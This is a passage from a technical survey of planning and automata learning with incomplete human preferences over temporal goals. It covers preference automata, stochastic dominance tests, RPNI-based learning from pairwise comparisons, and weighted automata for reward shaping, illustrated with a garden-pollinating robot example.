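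REMAP merges variables as soon as it establishes that they are equal, whereas QUINTIC sometimes has to guess which ones are. It starts with the guess that makes as many variables equal as possible, since this tends to give a machine with few states. If the guess fails, QUINTIC goes back and tries another. It also limits how many guesses it makes in a row and raises the limit only when all shorter sequences have failed, so that it cannot follow a wrong guess forever. Like REMAP, QUINTIC is proven to find the smallest correct machine.

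QUINTIC can also learn from a weaker form of feedback, in which the teacher says only that the predicted value of a counterexample is wrong, without giving the correct value. In tests, it learned all 25 target automata with either form. Knowing the correct value did not always reduce the number of guesses, but it usually reduced the time the solver needed.

On average, QUINTIC used at least as many comparisons as REMAP on every target, and its solver took longer on all but the trivial ones. Discounted sums and products were the hardest to learn. When Hsiung and colleagues removed the limit on guesses, the search for some product automata never finished.

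The teachers in these tests were again programs that answered without error and could check a whole machine exactly. This check is more of a burden in QUINTIC because, once the learner has settled on states and transitions, it submits one possible assignment of outputs after another until the teacher accepts one or none remain. A human teacher might therefore have to check many machines that differ only in their rewards.

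## Planning when some goals cannot be ranked

REMAP and QUINTIC need a teacher who can rank every pair of words. People sometimes leave pairs unranked, and a robot still has to decide what to do even if it has identified all of those pairs. In a random environment, the same policy can produce different outcomes on different runs, so the planner has to compare policies by the probabilities of their outcomes. One missing comparison between outcomes can then leave many policies unranked as well.

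Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, study this problem with the example of a garden. Its owner, Bob, has a bee robot that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Tulips have the shortest life, so Bob distinguishes four outcomes:

- p1: the robot pollinates tulips first, then at least one other kind of flower.
- p2: it pollinates at least two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids.
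- p3: it pollinates only tulips.
- p4: it pollinates at most one kind, and not tulips.

Bob likes p1 best and p4 least, but he does not rank p2 against p3. Rahmani and colleagues say such gaps can arise because an agent has to act before it knows all of someone's preferences, or because two outcomes have no common basis for comparison.

### The preference automaton

A preference automaton has states, labels and transitions like a DFA, but it has a preference graph instead of accepting states. The graph divides the states into groups and has arrows from worse groups to better ones. The automaton for the garden needs six states. The table assumes that the robot pollinates at most one kind of flower per step.

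| State | Pollinated so far | on tulips | on daisies | on orchids | Outcome if the run ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | nothing | q₁ | q₃ | q₅ | p4 |
| q₁ | only tulips | q₁ | q₂ | q₂ | p3 |
| q₂ | tulips, then another kind | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ | p1 |
| q₃ | only daisies | q₄ | q₃ | q₄ | p4 |
| q₄ | two or more kinds, tulips not first | q₄ | q₄ | q₄ | p2 |
| q₅ | only orchids | q₄ | q₄ | q₅ | p4 |

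The planner compares two words by the states in which they end. Two words that end in the same group are equally good. If the arrows lead from one group to the other, the word that ends in the second group is better. If they lead in neither direction, the words are incomparable. "Tulips, daisies" ends in q₂ and "orchids, daisies" in q₄, so the first is better. "Tulips" ends in q₁, so it is incomparable with "orchids, daisies".

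In the 2022 paper, the user has to supply this automaton. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, build it from LTLf formulas that the user has partially ranked. With t, d and o for the three flowers, p3 becomes

(¬d ∧ ¬o) U (t ∧ G(¬d ∧ ¬o))

The program translates each formula into a DFA and runs all the DFAs side by side, so a state of the combined automaton records the state of each one. It then lists the formulas that hold in each combined state and keeps only the most preferred. If Bob prefers goal A to goal B, a run that achieves both is therefore only as good as one that achieves only A.

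The rule for comparing these lists can, oddly, rank a run higher for achieving fewer goals. It makes y at least as good as x if every top goal of y is at least as good as some top goal of x. Suppose a hospital robot has two incomparable goals, to deliver medicine and to deliver a meal. One run does both, and another delivers only the medicine. The second run is at least as good as the first because its single goal is also on the first run's list. The first run is not at least as good as the second, because delivering the meal is not at least as good as delivering the medicine. The rule therefore ranks delivering only the medicine strictly above delivering both. A designer can prevent this by adding "deliver both" as a separate goal and ranking it above the other two. The problem does not arise in the garden example, where no run can have two of the four outcomes.

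### When one policy is better than another

The planner combines the automaton with an MDP of the garden, using the same product construction as for a DFA. The robot's battery lasts 12 steps, so every run ends, and the automaton's state at that point gives the outcome. Each policy therefore has a probability for each of the four outcomes.

Suppose policy X gives p1, p2, p3 and p4 the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and policy Y gives them 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. For each outcome, the planner adds up the probabilities of ending at least as well:

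| The run ends in | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| p2 or better (p1 or p2) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| p3 or better (p1 or p3) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| p4 or better (any outcome) | 1 | 1 |

One policy weak-stochastically dominates another if its value is at least as high in every row and higher in at least one. X is higher in the first two rows and Y in the third, so neither dominates the other. A third policy with the probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 would have values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 in the first three rows, so X would dominate it. The planner looks for policies that no other policy dominates.

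This test does not compare the total probability of avoiding p4. The 2024 paper therefore adds two more tests, also from the mathematics of partial orders. The strong test uses the same rows plus one for "p1, p2 or p3". The weak\* test uses all the rows of the strong test except the one for p1 alone.

The choice of test can reverse the result. Suppose a risky policy results in p1, p2, p3 and p4 with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and a cautious policy does so with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Both policies have a 0.6 probability of reaching "p1 or p2" and a 0.6 probability of reaching "p1 or p3". The risky policy dominates under the weak test because it is more likely to achieve p1, while the cautious policy dominates under the weak\* test because it is more likely to avoid p4. Neither dominates under the strong test. Rahmani and colleagues give a similar example.

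Giving the outcomes numeric values explains the reversal. Let p4 be worth 0 and the others v₁, v₂ and v₃. The expected value of the risky policy minus that of the cautious one is

0.2 · (v₁ − v₂ − v₃)

The risky policy is better if p1 is worth more than p2 and p3 combined, and the cautious one is better if p1 is worth less. Bob has not said which is true. In the garden, one policy weakly dominates another exactly when its expected value is at least as high for all values that fit his ranking and make p1 worth at least as much as p2 and p3 combined. The weak\* test instead assumes that p1 is worth at most as much as p2 and p3 combined. Only the strong test adds no assumption, because it covers all the values that fit his ranking.

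The strong test requires a lot of computation if many outcomes are incomparable. With ten incomparable outcomes between the best and the worst, the weak test needs 11 rows, not counting the one that is always 1, while the strong test needs 1,024, one for each subset of the ten.

### Finding policies that no other policy dominates

The planner can treat each row of the table as an objective. This gives a multi-objective MDP with the same states and transitions as the product but several sets of target states. In the garden example, the weak test gives three objectives: maximizing the probability of p1, of "p1 or p2", and of "p1 or p3". Policy X achieves the probabilities (0.5, 0.7, 0.6) and policy Y achieves (0.4, 0.5, 0.8). A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

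Dominance and Pareto optimality thus compare the same numbers. According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, a policy is nondominated exactly when it is Pareto-optimal. The theorem proves only that every Pareto-optimal policy is nondominated, but the converse follows from the same equality. If another policy did better on one objective and no worse on the rest, it would also dominate under the weak test. The 2024 paper extends the theorem to the other two tests.

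There are usually too many Pareto-optimal policies to compute them all. Rahmani and colleagues find some of them by assigning the objectives weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Each final state receives the sum of the weights of the targets it belongs to:

- p1 receives w₁ + w₂ + w₃.
- p2 receives w₂.
- p3 receives w₃.
- p4 receives 0.

The planner then computes the value of every earlier state x of the product, working backwards from the final states:

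V(x) = maximum over actions a of Σ T(x, a, x′) · V(x′)

where T(x, a, x′) is the probability of moving from x to x′ under action a, and the sum is over all next states x′. The action that achieves the maximum is the policy's choice in x. If all the weights are positive, the resulting policy is Pareto-optimal.

With equal weights, X scores 0.60 and Y scores 0.57, so the planner would choose X. With the weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, X still scores 0.60 but Y scores 0.66, so it would choose Y. The choice between policies that Bob's preferences leave unranked can therefore depend on the weights.

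### What happened in the garden

In the simulated garden, a bird moves at random, and the robot must hide whenever they are in the same cell. The robot cannot pollinate in the rain. The weather starts dry, and the probability of rain is 0.2 at the next step and rises by 0.2 with each further dry step. The MDP has 10,460 states, and the product has 36,649.

In the 2024 paper, Rahmani and colleagues computed policies for 1,000 random sets of weights for each of the three tests. No policy dominated another under the test it was computed for. The theorem guarantees this, so the result is a check on the program, not evidence that the method is useful. The table shows five of the policies for the weak test.

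| Weights for p1, "p1 or p2", "p1 or p3" | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.742, 0.208, 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.547 | 0.021 |
| 0.057, 0.488, 0.455 | 0.240 | 0.158 | 0.591 | 0.011 |
| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |
| 0.466, 0.412, 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.689 | 0.181 | 0.020 |
| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | 0.068 | 0.806 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

The probability of achieving p1 stays below 0.25 no matter how large its weight is. The robot needs at least 12 steps to achieve p1 and its battery lasts only 12, so a single delay by the bird or the rain makes p1 impossible.

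The weights are also hard to interpret. The first policy's weight for p1 is 13 times the second's, yet both achieve p1 with probability 0.240. The fourth policy has a weight of 0.466 for p1 but achieves it with probability 0.110. This is because the robot can reach the tulips in seven steps, and if it then fails to reach another flower, it has still achieved p3. Aiming for p3 therefore keeps p1 possible, while aiming for p2 rules it out. A user who wants a higher probability of p1 might do better to raise the weight of "p1 or p3" than the weight of p1 itself.

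In a second version, the robot moved in the intended direction only 70% of the time. This made it much harder to reach the tulips and then another flower. With equal weights, the planner now switched from tulips to the other flowers:

| Robot and test | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable movement, all three tests | 0.241 | 0.053 | 0.699 | 0.007 |
| Unreliable movement, weak | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
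| Unreliable movement, strong | 0.002 | 0.931 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Unreliable movement, weak\* | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

The last three rows differ because equal weights give p2 and p3 different values under each test. Each is worth a third as much as p1 under the weak test, half as much under the strong test and two thirds as much under the weak\* test. As p2 becomes more valuable relative to p1, it is less worthwhile to risk missing p2 for the sake of p1.

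In 2024, building the MDP and the product took about 5 seconds in total. The 2022 program, run on a slower computer, took about 8 minutes for the reliable robot and 40 minutes for the unreliable one.

### Turning priorities into one score

Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, avoid multiple objectives by requiring the user to rank all the acceptable outcomes, with ties allowed. Their language adds an "ordered or" to LTLf, which means "the first goal if possible, otherwise the second". If a formula lists m options and a run achieves the kth best, the run's dissatisfaction score is

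k / (m + 1)

A run that achieves none of the goals scores 1. For "visit b if possible, otherwise a or c", a run that visits b scores 1/3, and a run that visits a or c but not b scores 2/3.

The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected score. It translates the formula into a weighted automaton, which outputs k at the end of a successful run and 0 at the end of a failed one. A successful run gets a reward of m − k + 1, and a failed run gets 0. The score equals 1 − reward / (m + 1), so a standard MDP solver can minimize the expected score by maximizing the expected reward.

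To use this method, Bob would first have to decide how p2 and p3 compare. Here p4 counts as failure. The scores of policies X and Y depend on his decision:

| Bob's decision | Score of X | Score of Y | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p2 is better than p3 | 0.500 | 0.550 | X |
| p3 is better than p2 | 0.525 | 0.475 | Y |
| They are equally good | 0.567 | 0.567 | neither |

Using the score also involves assumptions about risk. In the example with a, b and c, a certain visit to a scores 2/3, and so does an even chance of visiting b or nothing (the average of 1/3 and 1). The planner therefore treats the two as equally good, although "b if possible, otherwise a or c" does not indicate how the person feels about such a gamble.

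Li and colleagues tested this formula on an 8-by-8 grid with holes that trap the robot. They compared the resulting policy with one that maximized the probability of visiting any of the three places. From most starting cells, their policy was more likely to visit b, while the other was more likely to visit a or c. The planner never took more than 0.1 seconds.

The language can also join two preferences and give one of them priority. A run must satisfy both preferences at least to some degree, or it scores 1. If each preference has two acceptable options, then among runs that satisfy both, a run with the best option for the more important preference always scores better than one with the second-best. In a second grid, an extra hole blocked the way to one region, and from some cells the robot could no longer satisfy the less important preference. All policies scored equally badly from those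 cells, so the planner could not use the scores to favor policies that satisfied the more important preference.

### Improving the outcome when chance allows

A robot can also start with a goal it is certain to achieve and switch to a better one if the opportunity arises. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) presents a planner that does this with incomplete preferences. The planner considers only whether a result is certain, possible or impossible, not how probable it is.

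A planner that considers only the goals a robot can achieve with certainty, and pursues one of the most preferred, can miss better results, as *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Incomplete Preferences over Reachability Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) shows. Suppose the robot can choose between two actions, and the first certainly achieves goal 1. The second achieves either goal 2 or goal 3, depending on chance, and both are better than goal 1. The robot cannot guarantee goal 2 or goal 3 individually, so this planner chooses the first action, although the second always gives a better result.

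Their planner therefore looks for improvements. A move is an improvement if the robot can afterwards guarantee a goal better than one of the best goals it could guarantee before. The planner removes every action that might have the opposite effect. It then marks the states that the robot can enter through an improvement and looks for a strategy that reaches a marked state. The strategy is called "safe and almost-surely improving" if it does so with probability 1, and "safe and positively improving" if it does so with probability above 0.

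In Kulkarni and Fu's example, a cleaning robot with a limited battery prefers regions B and E to region A, but B and E are incomparable. Moving into some cells carries the robot in a random direction. From one cell, with four units of battery, it cannot guarantee reaching B specifically or E specifically, but moving west guarantees that it will reach one of them. With only two units, it cannot guarantee reaching any of the three regions. Moving west is still worthwhile because the robot may end up in a cell from which it can certainly reach B or E.

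This kind of planning requires neither weights nor a complete ranking, but it ignores useful information about how likely outcomes are. A positively improving strategy may have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding an improvement. The planner also rejects a move that would secure a better goal 99 times out of 100 if, in the remaining case, it could guarantee only a worse goal than it could before.

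### Choosing between a partial order and a score

Research on incomplete preferences has since moved from single robots to two-player games. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (2024) covers turn-based games without randomness. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) adds randomness and lets both players move at once. In this second paper, the players have opposite preferences, and each wants the best outcome that the other cannot prevent.

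Using several objectives would make these games computationally hard, so Kulkarni and colleagues replace the partial order with a single number for each outcome, its rank. An outcome has rank 0 if no other is preferred to it. The program sets these outcomes aside, gives rank 1 to the best of those remaining, and continues in the same way. In the garden example, p1 would have rank 0, p2 and p3 rank 1, and p4 rank 2. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that rank does not fully capture incomplete preferences, but they prove that it is sufficient for finding the strategies they seek. Rank would be misleading as a general measure of quality, because an outcome the person has never compared with any other gets the same rank as the best outcome.

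A score is useful because a robot can follow only one policy at a time. Bob's preferences do not eliminate any of the five policies in the first garden table, although the policies' probabilities of p2 range from 0.011 to 0.806. Someone has to choose among them. If that person chooses by setting weights, the weights give each outcome a numeric value, so the planner ends up using a single score.

Even so, keeping the partial order until then has advantages. Any positive weights respect the preferences Bob stated, and he can wait to choose until the planner has worked out what is possible. He may be unable to say in general whether p2 is better than p3, but he may still be able to choose between a policy with an 81% chance of p2 and one with a 59% chance of p3 and a better chance of p1. Rahmani and colleagues did not test whether people can make such choices reliably. They also wrote the goals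 and ranking for the garden example by hand, though they suggest that a future interface could build the preference automaton from a human supervisor's feedback.

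## Learning a preference automaton from comparisons

Two of these researchers, Rahmani and Fu, have since developed a way to learn the preference automaton from a fixed set of answers instead of writing it by hand (*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, 2025). For each pair of words, a person says that one is better, that the two are equal or that they are incomparable. The learner has to work out both the goals and the partial order over them. Unlike the learner of Hsiung and colleagues, it does not choose the comparisons itself.

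### Why the smallest automaton is hard to find

Many automata fit any finite set of answers. An automaton with a separate state for every word can reproduce all the answers, but it predicts nothing about new words, so the learner looks for an automaton with few states. One state is not enough if the person has expressed any strict preference, because a one-state automaton ranks all words equally.

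Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some preference automaton with at most k states fits a given set of answers. A proposed automaton is easy to check by running each compared pair of words through it, but no efficient algorithm can decide every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The hardness proof starts from an older problem, deciding whether a DFA with at most k states can accept every word in one list and reject every word in another. Gold proved in 1978 that solving this kind of problem exactly is NP-hard, according to *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026). Rahmani and Fu translate the two lists into comparisons. For example, if the DFA must accept b and ab and reject a and bb, they rank b and ab as equal, a and bb as equal, and each accepted word above each rejected one.

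If a DFA with k states solves the original problem, ranking its accepting states above the others gives a preference automaton that fits the comparisons. Conversely, in any preference automaton that fits them, b and ab end in states of one rank, and a and bb in states of a lower rank. Making only the states of the higher rank accepting gives a DFA with the same number of states. The translation is quick, since the number of comparisons grows only with the square of the number of words, so an efficient method for learning preference automata would also solve the DFA problem efficiently.

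### Grouping the words by rank

The paper's main example has two letters, a and b, and an automaton that records whether each letter has occurred an even or an odd number of times. The letters have no meaning in the paper, but they could stand for pressing the switches of two lamps, both off at the start. The person prefers both lamps on, or both off, to having just one on, but cannot rank "both on" against "both off". The correct automaton has four states, each named here after the shortest word that leads to it:

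| State | Lamps | on a | on b | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | both off | a | b | both off |
| a | only the first on | (empty) | ab | one on |
| b | only the second on | ab | (empty) | one on |
| ab | both on | b | a | both on |

The states a and b share a rank but must stay separate, because pressing the first switch turns both lamps off in one case and on in the other.

The learner sees only comparisons. It first links every two words that the person called equal, and puts words in the same group if a chain of links connects them. This gives three groups, although the learner does not know what they have in common:

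- "Both off" contains aa, bb and aabb.
- "Both on" contains ba, abaa and abbb, among others.
- "One on" contains a, aba, abb, baa and bbb.

The learner treats each group as one rank and places one group above another if the person prefers any word in the first to any word in the second. For example, if the person prefers bb to abb, the learner places "both off" above "one on". The learner also adds every preference that follows from a chain of others. No chain links "both on" and "both off", so the learner treats them as incomparable.

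### Merging the states

The learner then arranges the words in a prefix tree, as Shah and colleagues' learner does. The tree has 15 nodes, one for each word and each beginning of a word. Nodes the person never compared, such as b, have no rank yet.

Rahmani and Fu reduce the tree to an automaton by adapting RPNI, an algorithm that Oncina and García published in 1992 for learning a DFA from accepted and rejected words. The learner goes through the nodes from shortest to longest prefix, alphabetically within each length, and tries to merge each one with the states it has already kept. Two states can merge if they have the same rank or at least one has no rank. If a merge gives a state two next states for the same letter, the learner merges those too, and then their successors where needed, to keep the automaton deterministic. If this would join states with different ranks, the learner undoes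 the whole merge and tries the next state.

| Node | What the learner does | Why, or what follows |
|---|---|---|
| a | keeps it as a new state | Merging it with the empty word would force a and aa together, which have different ranks. |
| b | keeps it as a new state | Merging it with the empty word would force a and ba together; merging it with a would force aa and ba together. |
| aa | merges it with the empty word | This also merges aab with b, and aabb with bb. |
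| ab | keeps it as a new state | For example, merging it with b would force ba and aba together. |
| ba | merges it with ab | This also merges baa with aba. |
| bb | merges it with the empty word | This also merges bbb with b. |
| aba | merges it with b | This also merges abaa with ab. |
| abb | merges it with a | This also merges abbb with ab. |

The result is the correct automaton with four states. Rahmani and Fu's program took an average of 0.074 seconds to find it.

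The learner makes the first merge that is consistent with the answers and never undoes it, so with too few words it can make a wrong merge early and build the rest of the automaton on it. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) lists as a limitation of RPNI that it does not fully specify the order of merges. The paper describes a later variant, evidence-driven state merging, as the state of the art for learning DFAs from examples. Rahmani and Fu did not test whether that variant would also help with preference automata.

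### When the learner is sure to be right

Rahmani and Fu prove that the learner finds the smallest correct automaton if the answers form a characteristic sample. This requires four conditions:

- **Every transition occurs.** Take the shortest word that leads to each state, here the empty word, a, b and ab, and add each letter to each of them. These words and the empty word make nine in all, and each must be the beginning of some word that the person compared.
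- **Different states look different.** If one of the four shortest words and one of the nine lead to different states, the person must have compared enough words to show it. Adding some ending to both must give words whose ranks differ according to the answers. For a and b, the ending a works, since aa turns both lamps off and ba turns both on.
- **Every state is the end of some word.** At least one compared word must end in each state.
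- **Every tie and strict preference follows from the answers.** The person need not compare every pair, because the learner can reason through chains.

The proof shows that the learner merges two words exactly when they lead to the same state. If they lead to different states, some ending gives them different ranks, which blocks the merge. If they lead to the same state, they have the same rank after any ending, so no correct answer can block the merge. Every transition occurs in the tree, so the learned automaton includes all of them.

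The learner's running time is O(m³|Σ|² + |S|³), where m is the total number of letters in all the words, |Σ| is the number of possible labels and |S| is the number of answers. The m³ factor is there because the tree has about m nodes, the learner may try to merge each with every earlier one, and each attempt may affect the whole tree. The |S|³ term accounts for the chains of equal and preferred words. This bound is consistent with the NP-completeness result, which concerns arbitrary sets of answers. On such a set, the learner still finishes in this time, but its automaton may be wrong or larger than necessary, and may lack some transitions.

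The four conditions refer to the correct automaton, which is unknown when the learner works with a real person. The learner therefore cannot check whether it has a characteristic sample or determine when to stop collecting answers.

### The garden experiment

Rahmani and Fu tested the method on the garden automaton, which has six states and four outcomes. They generated random words step by step, adding tulips, daisies or orchids or stopping, each with a probability of 0.25. They compared each word with a third of the words in the sample in one experiment and with half in the other. The correct automaton supplied all the answers, so none were wrong. The tests involved no people and no robot moving through the garden.

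For each number of words, the table shows how many of the ten samples drawn were characteristic, how many led the learner to the correct automaton, and the running time in seconds.

| Words | Characteristic, a third compared | Correct, a third compared | Time | Characteristic, half compared | Correct, half compared | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 3 | 0.14 |
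| 200 | 3 | 6 | 0.55 | 9 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 | 7 | 7 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 4.7 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 10.3 | 9 | 9 | 15.8 |
| 600 | 8 | 8 | 18.6 | 9 | 9 | 25.2 |
| 700 | 8 | 9 | 29.3 | 10 | 10 | 40.4 |

The learner never failed on a characteristic sample, as the theorem guarantees. It also found the correct automaton from some samples that were not characteristic, including three of the ten with 100 words in each experiment. One such success is doubtful, because the paper reports nine correct automata from the ten samples with 700 words and a third compared, but also reports that in two of those samples some tie or strict preference did not follow from the answers. The learner must get at least one pair of words wrong in such a sample, so no more than eight automata can have been correct.

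More words did not always help. When each word was compared with a third of the others, the learner succeeded on six of the ten samples of 200 words but only three of the ten samples of 300. With so few samples, this may be chance, but the extra words are also a likely cause, because each one adds ties and preferences that must follow from the answers. Almost every failure in the larger samples came from ties or preferences that did not follow. Missing transitions were not the cause, since no sample of 200 or more words lacked any, although eight of the ten 50-word samples in each experiment did.

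Words that visit only tulips are probably a weak point. The generator produces "tulips" once in 16 attempts but "tulips, tulips, tulips, tulips" only once in 1,024, so even a large sample contains just a handful of them. No other words share their outcome, so only comparisons between them can link them. If there are four such words and each pair has a one-in-three chance of being compared, the chance that "equal" answers link all four is only 28%. With a one-in-two chance for each pair, it rises to 59%. This would explain why comparing half of the words worked so much better than comparing a third.

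Comparing random pairs is therefore inefficient. Even 200 words require thousands of comparisons, and most of these are between common kinds of words whose relation the learner already knows.

### Missing and mistaken answers

If two groups of equal words have no link, the learner gives them different ranks. Suppose Bob thinks that one visit to the tulips is as good as four, but nobody asks him to compare them or links them through other words. The learner then treats the two as incomparable. It also cannot merge their states, so the missing "equal" answer makes the automaton larger than it should be. If the learner has too few words, it can also merge states that it should keep apart.

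If a strict preference is missing from the data, the algorithm also treats the pair as incomparable. It builds the groups from "equal" answers and the order from "preferred" answers, and any pair that these leave unlinked counts as incomparable. It uses the answer "incomparable" only to add the two words to the tree, so Bob's considered refusal to rank two outcomes has the same effect as never asking him. A planner that uses the automaton may then leave policies unranked even though Bob clearly prefers one of them.

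One mistaken answer can do more damage. Suppose that in the lamp example the person wrongly says that aa, which leaves both lamps off, is equal to ba, which leaves both on. All the words in those two groups then have the same rank. When the learner reaches b, it can merge b with a, because aa and ba no longer conflict. The remaining merges leave an automaton with two states, which records only whether the number of presses is even or odd, so it cannot distinguish "both on" from "both off". The algorithm does not detect the contradiction even if the person has correctly called two other words from these groups incomparable.

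Some mistakes would be easier to detect, because they create a cycle in the order of the groups. But Rahmani and Fu's algorithm has no step for finding or repairing them, and its guarantee assumes there are none.

*Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) sketches a method for learning other kinds of automata from data in which some labels are wrong. The method assumes a known error rate and counts how many observations a possible merge would contradict. If errors at that rate would rarely produce so many contradictions, the merge is probably wrong. This test would not be enough for preference automata, because a wrong "equal" joins two ranks before any merging starts. The learner would also need to form groups more cautiously, for example by requiring several "equal" answers before joining two large ones.

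### Choosing the pairs and planning at the same time

As a next step, Rahmani and Fu propose having the learner choose which pairs to compare, to keep the number of questions low. They also want it to update its automaton after each answer, since the present version has to start from scratch. They further propose combining learning with online planning, so that a robot could learn how to act directly from human feedback.

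No published follow-up seems to choose comparisons for a preference automaton yet. The closest work is Roy and Huang's method for learning a single LTLf formula. After each new label, it only deletes candidate formulas from its list, which can contain millions, instead of restarting. The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, such as that a delivery should follow a pickup. In one simulated example, a hint reduced membership queries from 20 to 16. If the learner uses hints only to decide which candidates to consider first, a wrong hint cannot prevent it from finding the formula.

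The same idea could work for preference automata, where the learner would look for a pair of words that two candidates rank differently. But Rahmani and Fu's algorithm produces only one automaton, so the learner would first need a way to generate alternatives. Updating the automaton is also harder than for a DFA. According to *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*, Dupont's 1996 incremental learner, which builds on RPNI, splits states when a new negative example conflicts with an earlier merge. With comparisons, a single "equal" answer can change the ranks of many states, so some merges the learner had rejected may become possible.

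Planning methods are more developed, although *Preference-based probabilistic planning with partially-ordered temporal goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2026) still relies on the user to supply the partial order. PALS, by Fishell and colleagues, combines preferences with learning to act. They demonstrate it on a simple taxi game, but it learns a policy for one game rather than a ranking of goals that a planner could reuse elsewhere.

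Combining the two could also reduce the number of questions. If a robot's battery is too low for it to reach the tulips, Bob does not need to rank the outcomes that begin with them. A learner that takes into account which outcomes are possible could ask only about outcomes whose ranking might change the robot's plan.

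## Learning the task and the policy together

The learner has to know what a robot can do in order to ask only about outcomes the robot can reach. In a new environment, the robot finds this out by trial and error. Rahmani and Fu left it to future work to combine this trial and error with learning the task, but a few other systems already do both in one loop. The robot acts, feedback on its runs improves the learner's model of the task, and the model guides the robot's further training.

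Learning the task and learning the policy can help each other. REMAP may ask a person to compare words that no robot could produce, whereas people who watch the robot's own runs compare only possible ones. A model of the task also helps the robot explore. Suppose the robot must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and its random movements get it through each stage one time in ten. It then completes the task in about one run in 1,000, and until it does, nobody can compare a complete run with an incomplete one. If early comparisons teach the learner that picking up the key is progress, the robot can practise that first and will reach the door more often.

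Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built such a loop with yes-or-no answers. Their learner proposes a sequence of subgoals, and a demonstrator tries it in the environment and reports whether it works. The learner builds an automaton from the answers, adds the automaton's state to the MDP's state, and learns a reward over the combined states. It repeats this until the reward works well enough. The method clearly outperformed several that infer a reward from demonstrations without a task structure, but it needs someone who can carry out the proposed sequences.

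Other methods use different kinds of human input, or none. *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback* (Wang, Trimbach and colleagues) trains a robot on temporal tasks using people's evaluations, which may be inaccurate. In *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a Non-Markovian Environment* (Neider and colleagues, 2021), the user can give advice about a reward that depends on history. *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues) uses no teacher and builds an automaton to uncover the sequence of objectives that leads to a rare reward.

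### Automata with weights

Smith and Wang, in *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks* (2025), use comparisons. Their model of the task is a weighted finite automaton, which gives each word a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. Wang and Atanasov (2021), in *WFA-IRL*, define one with m states by a list of m initial weights α, a list of m final weights β, and an m-by-m matrix W for each label. The value of a word with labels σ₁ to σₜ is

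h(σ₁ … σₜ) = α · W(σ₁) · … · W(σₜ) · β

The product of everything before β is a list of m numbers that records the progress so far. Each new label multiplies this list by one more matrix.

A DFA is a special case in which one number in the list is 1 and the rest are 0, and each label moves the 1 to the next state. For example, we can give the four states of the corridor automaton the final weights 0, 0.5, 1 and 0:

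| Word so far | Progress list | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| – A | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| – A – B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| – A – C | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

With other matrices, a weighted automaton can do things that no DFA or reward machine can, such as count without a limit. Two states are enough to count deliveries. The list starts as 1, 0, and each delivery adds the first number to the second, so after three deliveries it is 1, 3. With final weights of 0 and 1, the value is 3. But the list can take infinitely many values, so the product with an MDP may be infinite, as with a recurrent network. Wang and Atanasov chose weighted automata over recurrent networks because weighted automata can be trained more effectively on a small set of demonstrations.

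They learn the weights from demonstrations that come with numeric scores. As in L\*, the learner makes a table of beginnings and endings of words, but each entry is the score of the combined word. For the delivery count, with b for a delivery, part of the table is:

| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 |
| bb | 2 | 3 |

L\* would need three states because the three rows differ. A weighted automaton needs only two, because the last row is twice the second minus the first. For real data, Wang and Atanasov use singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a table by one with fewer independent rows, and calculate the weights from the result. They tested the method in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, on tasks such as fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal.

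### From people's comparisons to a trained robot

Comparisons don't provide these scores, so Smith and Wang have to get the weights in some other way. Their abstract outlines the following process:

1. People watch the robot and say which of two behaviours they prefer.
2. The learner uses a limited number of these answers to build a weighted automaton.
3. The automaton tracks the robot's progress through the task.
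4. This estimate of progress shapes the robot's reinforcement learning.

The abstract does not explain how the answers determine the weights. One option would be to replace R with h in the Bradley-Terry formula and find the weights that best predict the answers. The abstract also does not specify whether people compare new runs after the robot has improved, which matters if the first runs never reach the later stages.

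Nor does it give a formula for the shaping. A common choice is potential-based shaping, which adds

g · h(after the step) − h(before the step)

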